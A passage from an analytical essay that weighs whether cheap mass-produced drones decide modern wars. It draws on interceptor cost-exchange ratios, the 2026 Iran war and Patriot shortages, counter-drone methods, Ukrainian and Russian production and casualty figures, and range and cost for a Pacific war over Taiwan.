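Suppose an interceptor costs c and destroys its target with probability k, and the drone would otherwise do damage worth V. Firing is worthwhile when kV is greater than c. With a $4 million Patriot that works nine times in ten, V has to exceed about $4.4 million, regardless of the $35,000 the attacker spent on the drone. A drone heading for an empty car park wouldn't meet that threshold, but one heading for a radar, a fuelled aircraft or an occupied barracks easily would.

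The defender's cost problem returns when interceptors run short. Mark Cancian and Chris Park, who track American munitions for CSIS, concluded in July 2026 that there are "no good alternatives" to the Patriot and to THAAD, a larger and higher-flying interceptor, for stopping ballistic missiles, as Army Times (2026) reported. When stocks are short, firing a Patriot at a drone in March can leave the defender without one to stop a ballistic missile in July. The damage from that missile may far exceed the Patriot's $4 million price. Comparing the prices of drones and interceptors therefore exaggerates the defender's problem while interceptors are plentiful and understates it once they are scarce.

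Some officers object to judging air defence by cost-exchange ratios. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that air defence should be judged by its reliability, because a single failure can be intolerable, and that cost-exchange ratios should not decide which interceptors to buy for threats other than cheap drones.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded mainly by attacking the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. A ceasefire in April ended the first 39 days of fighting. A second, in June, soon fell apart and the strikes resumed. In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council told the United Nations that Iran had fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at its members (Kossaify, 2026, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*). In June the same official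 had said that the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 (Gulf Times, 2026, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*), so these totals can't be used to calculate the share that was intercepted.

Kateryna Bondar's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, published by CSIS, counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then between 190 and 392 strikes a day for the rest of the first week. Drones made up 71 per cent of the total, and the United Arab Emirates received more than half of it. The Emirati defence ministry said it had detected 1,422 drones by 8 March and intercepted 1,342 (94 per cent), according to Breaking Defense (2026). If each drone cost $35,000, Iran spent about $50 million on them, or $620,000 for each of the 80 that were not intercepted. If each cost $7,000, the figure per drone that got through would be about $125,000.

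Other countries did worse. Up to 4 March, Qatar stopped 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones, according to official figures in Al Arabiya English's *Iran's drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026). The sample of drones is small, but the result fits the complaint that costly air defences are weaker against slow, low-flying machines. The defenders supplied all of these counts, and the Emirates published less after ten days.

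The few that got through did serious harm. A drone killed six American service members at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. In response, Zhluktenko (2026) observed in *Lessons from Ukraine for Defending Gulf Airspace from Shaheds* that a defence can stop "most" threats and still fail to protect people. BISI's *The Shahed model* lists a Kuwaiti refinery, an Emirati gas complex, Dubai's airport and a radar at the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain among the places struck, and puts the price of oil at about 38 per cent above its pre-war level. Kuwaiti gunners, facing many targets at once, mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. An accurate cost-exchange ratio would include all of this on the defenders' side.

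CSIS estimates that American forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days of the Iran war, or 45 to 61 per cent of a stock of 2,330 (cited by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments*, 2026). Urbanski, in a commentary for RUSI, also says the United States used about half its Patriots. By late July 759 to 827 remained, roughly a third, along with 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

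Refilling the stock will take years. Park reports in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that Lockheed builds about 650 Patriots of the latest type a year and that half go to other countries. At 325 a year, replacing 1,500 would take about four and a half years, close to Urbanski's estimate of four to five. Park expects three years or more, because Lockheed plans to raise output to 2,000 a year and the 3,203 missiles in the Pentagon's latest budget request should start arriving in May 2029. More money raises output slowly, since the factories need new tools, staff and parts. Cancian says in Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* that the White House could shorten the wait by keeping every new missile. Allies would then wait longer, and Patriot stocks in Europe were already "beyond critical" in August, according to Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of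 US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). If Iran can really build 10,000 drones a month, it makes about as many in two days as Lockheed makes Patriots in a year.

Cheap drones did not cause this alone. Iran also fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, which the Patriot is meant to stop. The Emirates had engaged 433 of them by the end of March, according to the official count in Janes. The two weapons work better together, because drones clutter radar screens, tire crews and use up ammunition, which gives missiles a better chance of getting through. By July, Iran was combining them as American interceptors ran short, according to *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026).

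None of this stopped the bombing of Iran. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* acknowledges extensive damage to bases but finds that Iran's attacks did not reduce American and allied operations. Iran, a much poorer country, made the war very expensive for its opponents and left them short of missiles they would need against China. This is good but limited evidence for the second premise, and no evidence that cheap drones win wars by themselves.

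### Jamming

Patriot missiles were always the wrong weapon to use against most Shahed drones. Ukraine has faced Shaheds since 2022 and shoots down or misdirects the great majority by cheaper means.

Jammers are the most common defence against small drones, according to the Hoover Institution. An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on those frequencies, and the drone crashes or drifts. Larger drones steer by satellite navigation, so the defender can drown out the satellite signal or send the drone to the wrong place by imitating the signal, which is called spoofing. Jammers use no ammunition, and one can stop many drones in a row.

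Drone builders have found several ways round jamming. The simplest is to change frequency, which both armies in Ukraine do constantly. Many drones that the United States sent there became largely ineffective within weeks as the Russians adapted. A drone can also unreel a fibre-optic cable behind it to carry its signals, which leaves no radio link to jam, though the cable adds weight and can snag. Alternatively, software on the drone can recognise the target and finish the flight without a pilot. A better antenna can protect satellite navigation, and a Russian-made Shahed found in the Emirates apparently had one.

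Jamming does more to raise the price of attacking drones than to stop their attacks. This still helps the defender, because the cable and onboard computers needed to get around jamming cost money, and factories need time to change their designs.

### Guns and nets

Guns are the oldest form of air defence. Mobile teams with heavy machine guns and armoured vehicles with 35 mm cannon shoot at Shaheds for a tiny fraction of the price of a missile. Russia responded by flying its Shaheds higher, out of reach of the smaller weapons. Near the front, soldiers use shotguns. Azhnyuk told Smith about a Russian who shot down seven FPV drones before another got through, and added that the average man would die. At a few hundred dollars each, those eight drones cost less than one artillery shell.

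Nets over roads, trenches and vehicles catch drones or set them off at a distance from the target. They are cheap, but one drone can tear a hole for another to fly through. Nets protect only what stays beneath them and guns only what is within range, so neither can cover a whole country.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a fast, cheap drone that a pilot or its own software flies into an attacking drone. Ukraine's typically cost $2,000 to $4,000. Bondar reports official Ukrainian figures of more than 100,000 built in 2025 and a success rate above 60 per cent. At a 60 per cent success rate, each kill costs between $3,300 and $6,700.

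| Weapon | Cost | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about $4 million a shot | 114 times |
| Standard Missile-2 (naval) | $2 million a shot | 57 times |
| AIM-9X missile | just over $1 million a shot | about 29 times |
| Coyote (small American interceptor) | $125,000 a shot | 3.6 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,300–6,700 a kill | 0.1–0.2 times |

The last row reverses the ratio, with a kill costing much less than the drone if a Shahed costs $35,000. If Iran builds one for $7,000, a kill costs between half as much as the drone and nearly the same. The interceptor's price also excludes the radars, microphones, software and trained crews that find the target and send the interceptor to it. In its research on the American defence of Israel, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) treats sharing sensors and data, so that any launcher can fire on any sensor's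 information, as a bigger problem than the interceptor's price.

### Lasers and the 6,000 drones

A laser burns through a drone's skin, battery or camera. It must stay on the same spot for a few seconds, and each shot costs little more than the electricity. A microwave weapon sends out a wider beam that disrupts the electronics of everything inside it, so it can stop several drones at once, though only at short range. Drone makers can respond with shielding, evasive flying or more drones.

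Azhnyuk doubts that lasers will change much. In a conversation that Smith quotes and DeLong reprints, Azhnyuk describes questioning the maker of a 10-kilowatt laser. He says it needed about three seconds per FPV drone, had a range of perhaps two kilometres and cost roughly $3 million. The same money would buy 6,000 FPV drones at $500 each, and he didn't believe the laser could stop 6,000, or even 600, arriving together.

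The comparison treats the laser as though it were used up like a drone. If the laser destroyed ten drones a day for two years, each of the 7,300 kills would cost about $411 plus upkeep, which is less than the price of each drone. Against Shaheds, the drones destroyed would be worth more than the laser after 86 kills, if three seconds of fire were enough to destroy a much larger drone.

Azhnyuk, though, understates how easily drones can saturate a laser. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses two kilometres in 72 seconds, which gives the laser time to shoot down at most 24. If 25 drones arrive together, at a total cost of $12,500, at least one gets through. A second laser costs another $3 million, and the attacker can offset it with 24 more drones for $12,000. Hughes's salvo equations give the same threshold. The attacker therefore needs 25 drones rather than 6,000, along with 25 pilots or software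 to replace them.

Strategists have long called a defence "cost-effective at the margin" if adding to it costs less than adding enough attackers to beat it. A single laser fails this test badly against a massed raid but passes easily when attackers come a few at a time. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that critics apply the test only to missile defence and overlook what the defence protects. The objection is fair for cities and headquarters but weaker for a front line or a supply road, where the attacker can always find a stretch with no laser.

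### What the United States has bought

In September 2026 the Pentagon, trying to catch up on drone defence, announced ten contracts for counter-drone equipment with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*). The companies make radars, jammers, gun sights and other parts of a layered defence. The ceiling is the most the government may order. At the time it had committed $50 million, about 1 per cent, and the rest depended on Congress, which had not yet passed a budget. The general in charge, Matt Ross, said that demand was outrunning supply.

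By November the Pentagon had delivered over 24,000 counter-drone systems to the Middle East in a year, as well as some attack drones and boats, for about $782 million in total. The Pentagon credits the low-cost systems with "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio firmly in favor of the United States", according to a press release summarised in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has also said that the country has "flipped the cost curve".

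The Pentagon supports this claim with a count of deliveries, but calculating a cost-exchange ratio requires the number of drones destroyed and the cost of destroying them. The claim is plausible for Shaheds, since any commander with a $4,000 interceptor will stop firing Patriots at them. It can't be true of ballistic missiles, because the United States still has no cheap way to intercept them.

### Whose factories?

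Whether effective cheap defences would defeat the case for mass production depends on the type of defence. A single jammer, gun or laser can stop many drones, so a country that relied on them could hold out against a rival with far bigger drone factories. So far these defences have weakened drone attacks but not ended them.

An interceptor drone is normally destroyed along with its target. At a 60 per cent success rate, the defender needs about 1.7 interceptors for every attacking drone. Russia aims to build 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day. Ukraine was receiving about 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, enough to stop some 570 drones at that rate. So the defender also needs to mass-produce drones, using many of the same motors, batteries and cameras as attack drones.

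A defender doesn't need to match the attacker's production, however. Allowing for interceptors that fail, it takes $6,700 worth of them to stop a $35,000 Shahed, so a defender could hold on with about a fifth of the attacker's spending. Geography reduces that advantage, because the attacker chooses where to strike and short-range interceptors must already be there. A defender who must be ready for the full raid at each of five separate places needs to spend about as much on interceptors as the attacker spent on drones. If interceptors cost $2,000 each, the same spending would cover about ten places.

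Choosing where to strike helps the attacker most on the first night. Interceptors at the sites it didn't attack remain the next day, while the drones it used are gone, so over a long campaign the defender's cost falls back towards a fifth of the attacker's. Against a $7,000 Shahed, the defender has almost no cost advantage to lose, and the side with more factories keeps its lead in defence as well as attack.

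## What the war in Ukraine shows

Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has been a test of whether a lead in drone production wins wars. Russia and Ukraine both now build millions of drones a year, largely from Chinese parts, and neither has won.

### Output on both sides

All the production figures come from Ukrainian and Russian officials, who want to impress allies and worry the enemy. In January 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* put Ukraine's output at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. President Vladimir Putin has said Russia's forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024.

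The Russian figures for later years come from Ukraine's military. Those for 2026 are an enemy's estimates of a plan, which are weaker evidence than a count of finished drones. In April 2026 Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025, which implies about 4 million for 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). A month later Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, put the plan at 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*.

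| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 (all types) | about 140,000 (all types) |
| 2024 | 2.2 million (all types) | more than 1.5 million (all types) |
| 2025 | at least 4 million (all types) | about 4 million (FPV only) |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January; 10 million a year claimed in July (all types) | 7.3 million planned (FPV only) |

Larger Russian drones are easier to count because Ukraine's air force tracks them in flight and publishes totals after each raid. It recorded more than 50,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. That figure measures use rather than production, and it includes cheap decoys.

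Ukrainian officials also switch between deliveries, output and capacity when they count drones. In December 2025 the defence minister expected the armed forces to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. A month later the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. The drone maker Azhnyuk's figure of 4 million FPV drones for 2025 appears to be the total for drones of all types.

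A shortage of money explains much of the gap between how many drones Ukraine can make and how many it delivers. President Volodymyr Zelensky told a NATO industry forum in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but could not afford to (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*). According to OSW, the state set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025 and added about $5 billion in July. Even without the July money, that is more than $4,000 for each of the 4.5 million drones OSW expected. An FPV drone costs about $500, so much of the money must have gone to larger machines, and a total that counts both kinds equally is a poor measure of firepower.

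By July 2026 Zelensky was claiming that Ukraine made 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In the version of Smith's essay that DeLong republished, Ukraine uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day. That would be about 22 million a year, more than twice the output Zelensky claimed, so 60,000 is more likely a peak than an average.

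### Who counts the casualties

The claim that drones cause 96 per cent of Russian casualties is based on a single month, March 2026. Zelensky said drones had killed or severely wounded 33,988 Russians that month, while artillery and other attacks accounted for 1,363, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026).

Those numbers come from the Army of Drones bonus programme, which awards Ukrainian units points for hits they can prove on video. Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Drones eliminates over 35,000 occupiers in March* (2026) describes the total as soldiers whose death or serious wounding officials had verified on video. So 96 per cent is the drones' share of filmed casualties. Attack drones film their own approach, but most casualties from shells that land beyond a treeline go unfilmed. Semafor pointed out this bias when it reported the figure.

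A better estimate compares the filmed drone casualties with all Russian casualties. *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (h.ua, 2026) reproduces the defence ministry's monthly drone counts for 2026, which range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. The count for the first 25 days of October was 27,829, which implies about 34,500 for the whole month at the same pace. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that Russia lost 54,400 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in October, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Drones would then account for about 63 per cent. The General Staff's total is an estimate by an army at war, and if it is too high, the true share is larger.

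| Share | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| up to 70% | Bronk, 2025 | casualties on some parts of the front |
| 60% | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, January 2026 | Russian losses to FPV drones |
| more than 80% | Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, January 2026 | targets destroyed |
| 96% | Zelensky, for March 2026 | filmed Russian casualties |
| about 63% | calculated above, for October 2026 | filmed drone casualties as a share of estimated Russian casualties |

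Fedorov's figure of 80 per cent covers equipment as well as people. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, Ukrainian drones also knocked out or badly damaged more than 29,000 tanks, guns and other heavy weapons in 2025.

All these figures count casualties by the weapon that struck last. A drone gets the credit if it kills the crew of a vehicle that a mine stopped, and artillery gets the credit if it shells a platoon that a drone found. The figures also don't show how many of the same soldiers mines and shells would have hit if there had been no drones. They cover only Russian casualties, so they don't measure how well Russia's own drones perform.

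Even with these corrections, drones probably cause more than half of Russian casualties. In most earlier wars between large armies, artillery was the biggest killer.

### Why movement became deadly

Davis argues that any large group of soldiers on a front covered by cheap drones attracts attack. The military researcher Jack Watling calls the area where this happens the "zone of contestation".

Scout drones watch the ground almost continuously. When one finds a vehicle, a pilot several kilometres away launches an FPV drone at it. Davis calculates that one pilot, flying one drone at a time, can make six attacks on an advancing American M1A2 tank before the tank is close enough to shoot back. If each attack has a one in ten chance of success, the tank has a 47 per cent chance of being hit before it can fire at the pilot. The six drones cost about $3,000 in total. The tank crew must then find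 the pilot, who is probably in a trench or a cellar. A soldier firing a Javelin missile, by contrast, has to stand in the open, and the launch raises dust that gives away the position. FPV drones reportedly account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

Both armies have therefore spread out and gone underground. Smith describes soldiers hiding in dugouts for months, alone or in tiny groups. Russian military bloggers estimate that a soldier who reaches certain parts of the front survives for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. The bloggers often write to criticise their own commanders, so the figure may describe the worst places rather than typical ones.

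In January 2026 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said the strike zone was up to 20 kilometres deep and the next goal was 100, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine has since attacked roads and depots well behind the front, a campaign that Fedorov called a "logistics lockdown". A Russian blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War blamed these strikes for severe fuel shortages and disrupted troop rotations and ammunition supplies in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk.

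Very little ground changes hands as a result. Critical Threats estimates that Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres in October 2026 and lost about 167. By the General Staff's casualty figure, Russia had about 390 soldiers killed or seriously wounded for each square kilometre it took.

Sources disagree about who gained ground in November. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's estimate that Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, and Ukraine's count of 68,104 Russian casualties. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres and that Russia ended the month with a net loss. Both areas are small for a front about 1,000 kilometres long, since even 88 square kilometres would fit in a square less than 10 kilometres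 on a side.

### Why millions of drones have not brought victory

Most drones don't kill or wound anyone. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). If Ukraine was building 7 to 10 million drones a year, it made roughly 19 to 27 for each casualty. Some were scouts or interceptors, and others hit vehicles. Many missed, failed or were jammed.

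Dispersal also reduces the advantage of numbers, because Lanchester's square law doesn't hold when targets are hidden. Doubling the number of drones over an area where ten men are hiding shortens the search and lets pilots use several drones on one target, but there are still only ten men to attack.

Each side also increases drone production in response to the other. Davis describes this as the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as hard as she can to stay in the same place. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war as an example of competitive pressure overriding attempts to govern weapons, with both sides rapidly increasing production and use. A country that stopped building would probably be worse off, so both sides may need to keep building even if neither gets ahead.

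Drones are also better at killing soldiers than at occupying ground. As DeLong notes, an army still has to take, supply and hold territory, and ground robots may eventually do much of this work. Zelensky has hailed the capture of a Russian position using only drones, according to Semafor. But a single position is far smaller than a province, and most of the front still depends on people in dugouts.

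Drones could still decide the war by killing Russian soldiers faster than Russia can replace them. Fedorov says he aims to eliminate more than 50,000 a month, and in April he said that Russian losses had exceeded replacements for four months in a row. By the General Staff's count, total losses passed 50,000 in both October and November. Critical Threats also judges that Russia is recruiting too few soldiers to replace its losses. But Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, linked the jump in October to a hidden mobilisation in Russia. If he is right, casualties rose partly because more Russian soldiers arrived, and Russia may be able to keep finding more.

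### The sceptics, and what has happened since

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that drones have changed the battlefield without revolutionising war, because Russia and Ukraine kept copying each other. Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones as weapons, for example, and Russia was using them against Ukraine's offensive by the summer of 2023. The report covers the war up to August 2023 and draws on press reports, research papers, social media videos and confidential interviews. It warns that the videos almost exclusively showed successful strikes.

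Events have supported the argument about copying. The Ukrainian estimate of Russian FPV drone output in 2025 is about 4 million, more than the 3 million Ukraine expected to receive. New designs also spread faster now. According to Semafor, a Ukrainian government adviser told CBS that a model can go to the front, get criticism from soldiers and come back improved in as little as a week.

The same CNAS report's judgments about firepower now look weaker. It held that finding targets mattered more than striking them and that even large numbers of small drones could not match artillery, at a time when Ukraine was building fewer than a million drones a year. A shell still carries far more explosive than an FPV drone, but drones now appear to cause most Russian casualties. The report also called jamming the most effective defence, but fibre-optic cables and onboard targeting software have since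 made it less effective. It did allow that more autonomous and better-connected drones might one day transform war.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues argued more generally that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding. A drone, like any other aircraft, has to find its target without being found itself. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had seemed decisive, and traced much of the drones' success to weak or badly coordinated air defences.

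In the early months of the war, Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones, which cost millions of dollars each, bombed the Russian columns advancing on Kyiv, but they became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. FPV drones are harder to defend against, because a defender can't afford to fire an anti-aircraft missile at each one. Their pilots still have to hide, however. According to CNAS, both armies use tracking software to find and attack drone operators.

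Bronk objects that Ukraine came to rely on small drones partly because it was short of artillery shells and other heavy weapons. If he is right, drones cause a large share of casualties partly because other weapons are scarce, and a better-supplied army would not need to copy Ukraine's mix of weapons. He also points to Russia's glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance and released by crewed aircraft from tens of kilometres behind the front. A glide bomb can carry hundreds of kilograms of explosive, enough to collapse shelters that protect soldiers from drones carrying a kilogram or two.

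Ukraine's choices since then weaken the argument about shortage. It has increased drone production every year, and its General Staff says it is replacing soldiers with ground robots. But it also lists longer-range artillery ammunition among its priorities, so its commanders don't regard drones as a complete substitute for artillery.

### Hedgehog 2025

The best-known reply to the sceptics draws on Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise held in Estonia in May 2025. More than 16,000 troops from 12 countries took part, alongside Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them on loan from the front. In one scenario, a battle group of several thousand, including British and Estonian troops, tried to attack. A participant who played the enemy said the troops walked about without disguise and left their tents and armoured vehicles in view.

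In a military exercise against a NATO force, about ten Ukrainians on the opposing side mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 strikes on other targets in roughly half a day. Aivar Hanniotti, a specialist in unmanned systems, said that the opposing force as a whole had been able to "eliminate two battalions in a day" and that NATO's side never reached the opposing force's drone teams.

The story became public in a February 2026 press report, which Smith quotes. Most of the people describing NATO's failure had been on the opposing side in the exercise, and simulated hits don't account for misses, duds or much of the defender's response. In a real war, a unit that had just lost 17 vehicles would also stop parking in the open.

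Still, Hedgehog is good evidence that an army unprepared for drones would suffer badly at first, though only weak evidence that mass production matters. Ten people did the damage in half a day, so they can't have needed many thousands of drones. Their advantage was experience, which NATO's armies could gain with far fewer drones than Ukraine uses in a week.

### Lacking drones and having fewer

Both sides in Ukraine have had large numbers of drones since 2023, so the war is a test of whether having more than the enemy matters. The Hedgehog exercise in Estonia didn't test this, because only one side knew how to fight with drones.

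The production figures give a rough answer:

- In 2023 Ukraine reported nearly six times Russia's output, and its summer offensive failed.
- In 2024 its lead was about 1.5 to 1, and Russia slowly gained ground.
- In 2025 output was roughly equal, or Russia was ahead in FPV drones, and Russia went on advancing.
- In the autumn of 2026, with both sides building on a similar scale, Russia's advance stalled and in some months reversed.

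Ukraine's success in the war did not track its lead in drone production, but this comparison is crude. In 2023 drones caused a far smaller share of deaths than they did later, and Russia had more aircraft and better military drones for reconnaissance and strikes behind the lines. Russia has also had more men throughout the war. Without its early lead, Ukraine might have lost much more ground, and drones probably helped it survive against a larger country.

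The war shows that the side with more drones doesn't always win. It supports the weak claim, that a modern army can't do without drones, much better than the strong claim, that drone production will decide great-power competition. It doesn't show what a lead of ten or a hundred to one would do, which is the kind of lead Smith and Azhnyuk expect China to have.

### What carries over to other wars

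*Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a RAND study by Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues, identifies the new or notable features of the fighting in Ukraine. It then examines whether each would recur in a war between NATO and Russia or between the United States and China.

The researchers' main reason for caution is that neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air. Because neither side's bombers can fly freely over the front, both rely on artillery, long-range weapons and small drones. The researchers expect Western air forces to control the skies in a war with Russia, which would remove many of the constraints that Ukraine faces. However, control of the air does not always stop drone attacks. Iranian drones were still reaching the Gulf after American and Israeli aircraft had bombed Iran for 39 days.

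Other lessons from Ukraine apply more easily to great-power competition. RAND researchers find that long wars require weapons that a country can replace cheaply and quickly, and that production decisions, including those made before the war, could determine battlefield results. They also conclude that even strong states need outside help in a long war, and that competence matters at least as much as technology. These findings support building drones in quantity, but they also suggest an advantage for the side with better allies and better-trained officers.

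For the United States, they recommend affordable long-range munitions, faster purchases of one-way attack drones and uncrewed boats, and more weapons that can shoot down large numbers of drones. They expect the difference between one-way attack drones and cruise missiles to fade as the drones improve.

A struggle for the air like the one over Ukraine could recur in the Indo-Pacific, according to Hvizda and colleagues. The distances would be much greater. Ukraine's strike zone was up to 20 kilometres deep in early 2026, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

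## Cheap drones in a war across the Pacific

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has long left it unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, although President Joe Biden said repeatedly that it would. American commanders plan for that war, and their forces would start from much further away than China's. The large American air base on Okinawa is about 640 km from Taipei, and Guam is about 2,700 km away.

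### Bronk's case

Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that American and Chinese forces would meet mainly in the air and at sea, with ground combat only on Taiwan and perhaps a few smaller islands. To help Taiwan, the United States would have to bring firepower across thousands of miles of ocean, past Chinese missiles, aircraft and ships. The small drones that dominate the Ukrainian front can't fly that far. Even FPV drones on the longest fibre-optic cables in common use reach only about 15 miles (24 km).

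Small drones also couldn't protect the Americans who did get there. China has thousands of ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles that could hit bases, aircraft carriers and refuelling planes, and Bronk sees no way to stop them without interceptors costing millions of dollars each. Chinese fighters fly too high and too fast for a small drone to catch. Shooting them down takes advanced air-to-air missiles, launched from either crewed or uncrewed aircraft.

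Bronk thinks the main weakness of American fighters is their range rather than their price. They can fly only 350 to 600 miles out and return without refuelling, so they need tanker planes, which would have to fly dangerously close to Chinese forces. Larger uncrewed aircraft could help, but Bronk expects long-range attack drones to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and the best uncrewed combat aircraft $20 million to $30 million. The attack drones would mostly do jobs that cruise missiles and decoys have done for decades. He thinks the United States already has the right kinds of weapons but too few of them.

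Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued similarly earlier in 2025 in *America's Eroding Airpower* that weapons for a Pacific war need more range than most drones have, and that cheap drones can't get through China's unusually strong air defences. Pettyjohn also feared that the Pentagon was delaying new fighters to pay for drones.

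Caitlin Lee, a drone specialist at the Mitchell Institute, writes in War on the Rocks' *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan* that drones may need to fly 1,000 nautical miles (about 1,850 km) or more to complete a mission around Taiwan. The institute belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it has an interest in advanced aircraft. The American LUCAS flies 700 km and Ukraine's FP-1 flies 1,600 km. A one-way drone doesn't have to fly back, but a LUCAS launched from Okinawa could reach Taipei and not the middle of the Taiwan Strait, some 200 km further on.

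Speed matters too. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h would need about 15 hours to get from Guam to Taiwan, while an invasion fleet sailing at 20 knots could cross the Taiwan Strait in less than five.

### What range does to the price

Missiles and one-way drones aimed at ships don't shoot at each other, so the linear form of the equal-budget test applies. Under it, the cheap weapon is the better buy if its price advantage, c, is larger than the expensive weapon's advantage in effectiveness, q.

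Figures in *Hellscape for Taiwan* give a rough value for q. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) estimate that a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones on a Chinese fleet near Taiwan would hit two or three ships. Fifty Harpoon anti-ship missiles added to the raid, flying without satellite navigation, would hit about seven more. At those rates it takes about 40 drones or seven missiles to hit one ship, so a missile is worth between five and six drones.

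The table applies those rates to other weapons. The prices of the LUCAS, the ERAM (a new, cheap American missile) and the LRASM (a stealthy anti-ship missile) come from CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*.

| Weapon | Price | Needed per ship damaged | Cost per ship damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS or similar drone | $35,000 | 40 | $1.4 million |
| Drone with Pacific range | $300,000 | 40 | $12 million |
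| Missile at the ERAM's price | $250,000 | 7 | $1.8 million |
| LRASM | $3 million | 7 | $21 million |

An LRASM costs 86 times as much as the $35,000 drone, and the drone is the cheaper way to damage a ship if that ratio is above about six. At $300,000 per drone, a price within Bronk's range, the ratio is ten, which leaves little margin. If it took four LRASMs to damage a ship instead of seven, the $300,000 drone would have no advantage. The cheap missile would easily beat the long-range drone if it hit ships as often as a Harpoon does.

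The estimate makes the missiles look more effective than they would be alone, because the drones in the raid distract the ships' defences. It also favours the drones by counting every damaged ship equally, however bad the damage. A Shahed-type drone carries 50 to 100 kg of explosive, which could wreck a ship's radar but probably wouldn't sink the ship, while an LRASM carries about 450 kg.

The case for uncrewed combat aircraft is weaker. The US Air Force wants at least 500 in service by 2032, and it originally expected each to cost about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Officials say the programme is now beating that estimate. At a third of the price, c is 3, so the F-35 is the better buy if it is more than nine times as effective under the square law, or more than three times under the linear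 law.

Long range alone does not explain a price of $30 million. By Hammes's figures, the $3 million Valkyrie flies further than either of the aircraft the Air Force is buying. Much of the extra money must pay for speed, sensors and the ability to fight other aircraft. At $3 million, c against the F-35 is about 30, so a long-range aircraft can still be cheap if its owner accepts lower performance in other respects.

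The US Air Force is also buying simple cruise missiles in bulk, and its budget documents show plans for nearly 28,000 over five years, or about 5,600 a year. If Bronk is right that long-range attack drones do much the same job as cruise missiles, the case for cheap mass production applies to these missiles too.

### Carrying the drones closer

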